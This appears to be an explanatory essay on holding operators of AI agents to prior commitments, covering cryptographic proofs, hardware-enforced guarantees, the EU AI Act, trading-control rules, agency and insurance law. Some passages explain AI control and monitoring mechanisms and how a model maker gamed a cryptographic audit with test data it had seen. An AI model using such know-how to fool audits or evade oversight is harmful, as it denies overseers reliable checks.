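A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the rule. A simple example uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who suspects that the balls are identical. The friend hides them behind their back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and asks you which happened. If the balls were identical, you would be right half the time by luck, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't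 know which one is red.

Joshua Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* applies such proofs to official decisions. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the resulting logs, which let the public check that every decision followed the same policy. For the invoices, the company would first publish c = H(r || m), where m is now the secret rule in the form of a program. When it holds an invoice x, it announces the decision y and proves that it knows some r and m for which both of these are true:

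c = H(r || m) and m(x) = y

The supplier can check the proof against the commitment c that the company published before the invoice arrived. The proof doesn't show that the rule is fair. The secret rule could hold everything from this supplier, unless the company also proves that the rule ignores names.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use the same combination to show how someone can run a mechanism, such as an auction, under rules they have committed to but not disclosed, while participants can still verify the outcome. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies the combination to governments that access private data under secret rules.

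This scheme is hard to apply to agents built on language models. The "program" in the proof would be the whole model, with its billions of numbers, and the operator often rents the model from a provider who won't share them. The computing required is another obstacle. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of research that described compact proofs as needing far too much computing to be practical for machine-learning training, though the research aimed to reduce that amount. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, but an agent may run its model thousands of times in a night.

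Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If the company picks the random numbers, it can rerun the model until it gets an answer it likes, then prove that the model gave that answer. This is the same trick as with the eight records, and the remedy is similar. The random numbers have to come from someone outside the company or from a commitment the company made earlier.

Even a valid proof about a model may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Luck and colleagues built a model that provably scored over 99% on an auditor's test data but under 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but the model's maker had seen the test data before committing to the model and had chosen training data to suit it. They examined nine published auditing schemes and found that six were at least partly open to this attack. They recommend that auditors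 use fresh data that is independent of the model, which in practice means keeping it from the maker until the maker has committed.

It is more practical to prove something about each action and ignore how the agent chose it. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026), an action comes with a proof that it meets an agreed policy, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires such a proof before the agent can act. In its travel example, the agent may spend at most 2,000 and may disclose personal data only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock checks a proof before each step and returns the reason if it refuses. When the agent proves that it has met the goal, the program releases the money from escrow without anyone's approval.

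Like a payment mandate, this method would suit the invoice limits, but someone must first write the policy as an exact condition. If the bank had signed the amounts, the company could prove to one supplier that the night's total stayed below a secret ceiling without revealing what it paid the others.

### Hardware that enforces a commitment

Under all of these methods, the operator can still break the terms and face the evidence later, unless a program can block the agent's action. The operator usually controls that program too. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose moving the control into the AI chip's housing, where the owner can't reach it (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*).

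In a design called FlexHEG, a "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed case with the AI chip and monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. It can sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. It can also block work that violates a set of rules. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

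Whether this binds the owner depends on who may change the rules. Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the owner alone to a group of states acting together. The rules don't bind an owner who can change them alone. To be bound, the owner must give up that power or share it with others who must agree to any change, so that the owner can't revoke the rules alone even if they become expensive to follow. A company could commit in this way to running a powerful model only with certain safeguards.

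Petrie and colleagues are concerned with rivalry between states, and they discuss rules about such things as where chips are, how much computing went into a model and which devices may run it. A chip could perhaps block an agent from running without its payment filter, but it can't detect whether a supplier delivered the goods. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. The design must withstand tampering by governments, and its plans must be open so that rivals can inspect them.

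Rules that nobody can revoke are dangerous if they turn out to be wrong, so the design allows updates. The chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. The owner would then depend on whoever issues the updates, who could change the terms of the commitment or shut the chips down by withholding the next update.

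## What makes a commitment binding in law and in practice

Even if a supplier can prove that the finance manager broke a commitment, someone must be able to impose a consequence. The finance director can discipline the manager as an employee. The supplier can sue the company if their contract contains the promise, and a public authority can fine the company if it has broken a law. Legislators wrote little of the relevant law with AI agents in mind, so courts and regulators will mostly have to apply rules written for other purposes.

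### Statements the EU AI Act requires before use

The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring a prior commitment. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess how the system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and to notify a supervisory authority of the results. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. One such deployer might be a city council whose agent assesses housing benefit applications and recommends decisions to an official.

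| What the deployer must describe | What the council might write | Nearest part of a commitment record |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The agent recommends, an official decides | Purpose |
| How long and how often it will use it | Every working day for a year | Limits |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, including those who don't speak the local language | None |
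| The specific risks to those people | The agent treats badly translated documents as missing | None |
| How humans will oversee it | An official reads every application that the agent would refuse | Escalation conditions |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Reopen the refused applications within a week and hear complaints | The operator's own conduct |

The invoice manager could improve the commitment record by adding the two rows that have no equivalent in it. Article 27 doesn't require a test of success or a list of things the agent may not do. It also covers only the first use of a system, with updates when the deployer considers that something has changed, so it is much less specific than a record for one night's run.

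Article 27 requires the council to describe what it will do if things go wrong, but doesn't expressly require the council to do it. The penalties are also uncertain. RGPD's *Article 99* reproduces the Act's list of duties whose breach can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list includes Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends mainly on national law. Each country also decides how far to fine public bodies, the main group Article 27 covers. A country may be free to require more of its own authorities. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law doesn't stop public authorities from carrying out broader assessments or refusing to use AI at all.

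Article 26 regulates the deployer's conduct more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 14 mainly covers the provider's design of the system. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.

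None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as the council's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A council that starts using an existing system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it must write an assessment.

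The same amendments let deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. This saves work, but a paragraph about storing applicants' data securely may not help them decide when the agent should stop.

The European Commission's preliminary view, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. A system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the Commission's draft guidelines. Paying suppliers isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so these three articles will probably never apply to the invoice agent.

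The council's applicants will be better placed. Under the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, people have a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. They can also complain to the supervisory authority. An applicant can therefore ask what part the agent played in a refusal, but this right doesn't entitle them to make the council keep every promise in its assessment.

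### Commitments made during an investigation

The 2026 amendments also created a way to turn a company's own promises into legal duties. When the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, investigates a company, the company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. If the company then breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the breach continues. The AI Office must publish its decision and name the company.

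This procedure begins only once the AI Office suspects a breach, and it covers few operators. The AI Office supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's maker or another company in its group developed. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer made the system or belongs to the maker's group. A model developer that runs its own agents could be covered, but the finance manager's company and the council could not.

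### Limits on automated trading

Financial regulators have required limits on automated decisions since at least 2010, when the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to a stock market. The SEC's release, on the US government site govinfo, requires controls reasonably designed to block any order that exceeds a pre-set credit or capital threshold or looks like an error. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control, so customers can't relax them. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that brokers must document and maintain the controls.

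EU rules are similar. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), investment firms must check orders before submitting them and set up real-time alerts for breaches of the limits. They must also have a "kill functionality" that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. The kill functionality can't reverse completed trades, just as switching off the invoice agent can't recall money already paid. Article 5, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires firms to settle how they will develop and test an algorithm before they deploy it.

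Knight Capital, a US broker, was the first company the SEC charged under its rule. In 2005 Knight moved some code in the system that sent its orders to market. This broke an old function that Knight no longer meant to use but left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customer orders set off the broken function, which couldn't recognise when an order was complete. In 45 minutes the system sent more than four million orders, roughly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

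The SEC (2013) found that Knight had set capital thresholds but relied on controls that couldn't block orders exceeding them. Knight also hadn't connected the account that received the trades to the automated checks on the firm's total exposure. A finance manager would make the same mistake by putting the 60,000-euro limit on one bank account and letting the agent pay from another.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious incident. An escalation condition could fail in the same way if the agent emails the manager but keeps making payments. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering how the order system itself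 might malfunction.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave Knight a much stronger reason to be careful. Fines matter more when an agent's mistakes cost other people money. The SEC based its case on the controls Knight lacked, so it didn't need to prove that anyone had intended or foreseen the faulty orders.

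These rules would be hard to extend to agents in general. Traders reach the market through a limited number of registered brokers, so a regulator can require limits at the brokers. Banks and payment companies could play a similar role for agents that spend money, but nobody plays that role for a research leader's agent that emails confidential manuscripts.

### What an agent's actions bind the operator to

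In law, an "agent" is normally a person or company with authority to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. This status doesn't release the operator from what the program agrees to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions.

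A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

A private limit may therefore give the operator little protection against outsiders. Suppose the invoice agent can also order office supplies, and it accepts a quote for 9,000 euros although the manager's limit is 5,000. A supplier who didn't know about the limit would have a good argument that the company must pay. Under ordinary agency law, people can't rely on authority they know an agent lacks, and a court might well reason the same way about software. This gives operators a selfish reason to publish exact limits, because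 a supplier who has read the limit will have a much weaker claim to the 9,000 euros.

The prior commitment may not be a contract. In common-law countries, a promise usually needs something in return before a court will enforce it, although people who reasonably relied on a promise sometimes have a claim. The simplest solution is to put the commitment in the supply contract. The contract could require the company to pay a supplier 200 euros for each day the company is late in reporting a breach, so the supplier wouldn't have to prove a loss. The sum has to be reasonable, since courts often refuse to enforce a payment that is really a punishment.

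### Public promises that prove false

A consumer protection authority can act against a company that breaks its public promises, even if those promises aren't in any customer's contract. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements, but it generally can't impose a fine for a first offence. It usually obtains an order first, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The FTC later accused it of breaking the settlement order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

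Consumer law can apply to a company that advertises "a human checks every payment" when nobody does. State authorities can bring similar cases, and California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances. Consumer law is much less likely to cover a commitment that a manager makes in a private email to the finance director, or one made by a person whose agent books the family holiday.

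### Insurance conditions and registered agents

Insurers can hold operators to their statements without waiting for a regulator. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber insurance policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only to protect its firewall, and the two companies agreed to cancel the policy.

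An insurer could ask the finance manager similar questions, such as whether the bank rejects transfers above 5,000 euros and who can change that setting. The answers would be more precise than most public promises, because a vague answer may lead to a higher premium or no cover. But if the company's false answer cancels the policy, the company may be unable to pay a supplier who has suffered a loss. Since 2016, English law has generally prevented insurers from refusing a claim over a broken condition if the breach couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. For instance, an operator who forgot to file a report would normally still be covered for a theft that the report couldn't have prevented.

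Insurance and lawsuits both require someone to know whose agent caused the harm. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, argues that contract, tort and agency law can't fill this gap alone, and proposes a register of agents with three levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration also gives it a defined legal status and offers legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage people to register.
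- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money promised in advance to cover claims, and a contract in a form that both people and software can read, for resolving disputes.

Werbach expects the register to supply the information that insurers need, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

Limited liability is the riskiest part of the proposal. It could attract operators who would otherwise stay anonymous, but a rich owner whose liability was capped at a 100,000-euro bond would have no more reason to take care than an operator with only 100,000 euros to lose. Werbach would let courts set the limit aside as a backstop, much as they can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts. If breaking a recorded commitment were one of the grounds for doing so, operators would have a strong reason to keep it. The register would also have to record the commitment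 itself, because an identifier shows who owns the agent but not what the owner promised.

### Developers' safety frameworks under pressure

The best-known voluntary commitments in the field are the safety frameworks of companies that develop advanced AI models. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities the developers will test for and what safeguards they will apply. They bind only the developers, so an operator that uses one of the models to pay invoices has promised nothing in them. They are still useful evidence of what happens to public promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

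In 2023 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model under its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

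Anthropic may be right, and a company shouldn't keep a promise that has become dangerous, but competition was foreseeable in 2023. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends conditional promises for cases where acting alone would be costly and ineffective. The company would commit to act if it received assurance that its competitors would too, and would explain how they could give that assurance. AI Lab Watch also wants companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments. A conditional promise would have been more honest from the start, though it would do little to bind the company if the company alone decided whether the condition had been met.

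Anthropic could change its promise because nobody else's consent was necessary, much as executives could once cancel their share-trading plans.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still revise its framework, and even weaken it, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

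### Whether liability rewards vague promises

An operator who may have to pay for breaking a precise promise has a good reason to make a vague one. If a promise to report breaches within 24 hours carries a 2% chance each year of a 10,000-euro penalty, it costs the operator an average of 200 euros a year, while a promise to report "promptly" costs almost nothing. The law can strengthen this incentive. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader who breaks a code of conduct that it has publicly agreed to follow can be found to have misled consumers, but only if the commitment it broke was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational.

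An operator can safely say nothing only if nobody requires it to be specific. The SEC charged Knight with lacking an adequate written description of its controls, so saying less would not have helped. Article 27 similarly prescribes what an assessment must contain. Customers and insurers can refuse to deal with an operator who won't give figures. Exact limits can also protect the operator from unauthorised orders. In the example above, the 24-hour promise would be worth giving if a customer paid 300 euros more a year for it.

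A council could fill in every box on a required form and still give vague answers, such as describing its oversight as "appropriate review by trained staff". The official who receives the form would have to reject such answers, which takes time and some knowledge of how agents fail. The objection that commitments can be vague is therefore strongest against voluntary ones that nobody is paid to check.

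### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for looking away from the road, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a machine for hours and take over in seconds. US accident investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety culture.

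A signed commitment record could put the finance manager in a similar position. The company may have chosen the agent, refused to pay for a second approver and insisted that all 400 invoices go out by morning. If the agent fails, the company can point to the manager's signature. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one speaker warned that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

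The AI Act puts the duty on the deployer, usually an organisation, and requires that its overseers have real authority and support. The SEC likewise charged Knight, not the staff who ignored the emails. But these rules don't stop an employer from dismissing the person who signed. A company can also give an employee authority on paper while making it clear that stopping the agent would be unwelcome. Baum and colleagues want an overseer's role to be "genuinely discharged, rather than merely formally assigned". On their view, a person may owe an explanation without being at fault, but a manager who explains a failure honestly may still get the blame.

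The commitment record can reduce this risk if it also names the people who made the other decisions. The director who chose the agent and set the deadline could sign for those choices, and the manager could sign only for the limits and checks that he or she controls. The manager should be free to refuse to sign, and to stop the run without asking anyone. If the company won't agree to that, someone with the power to change the terms should sign instead.
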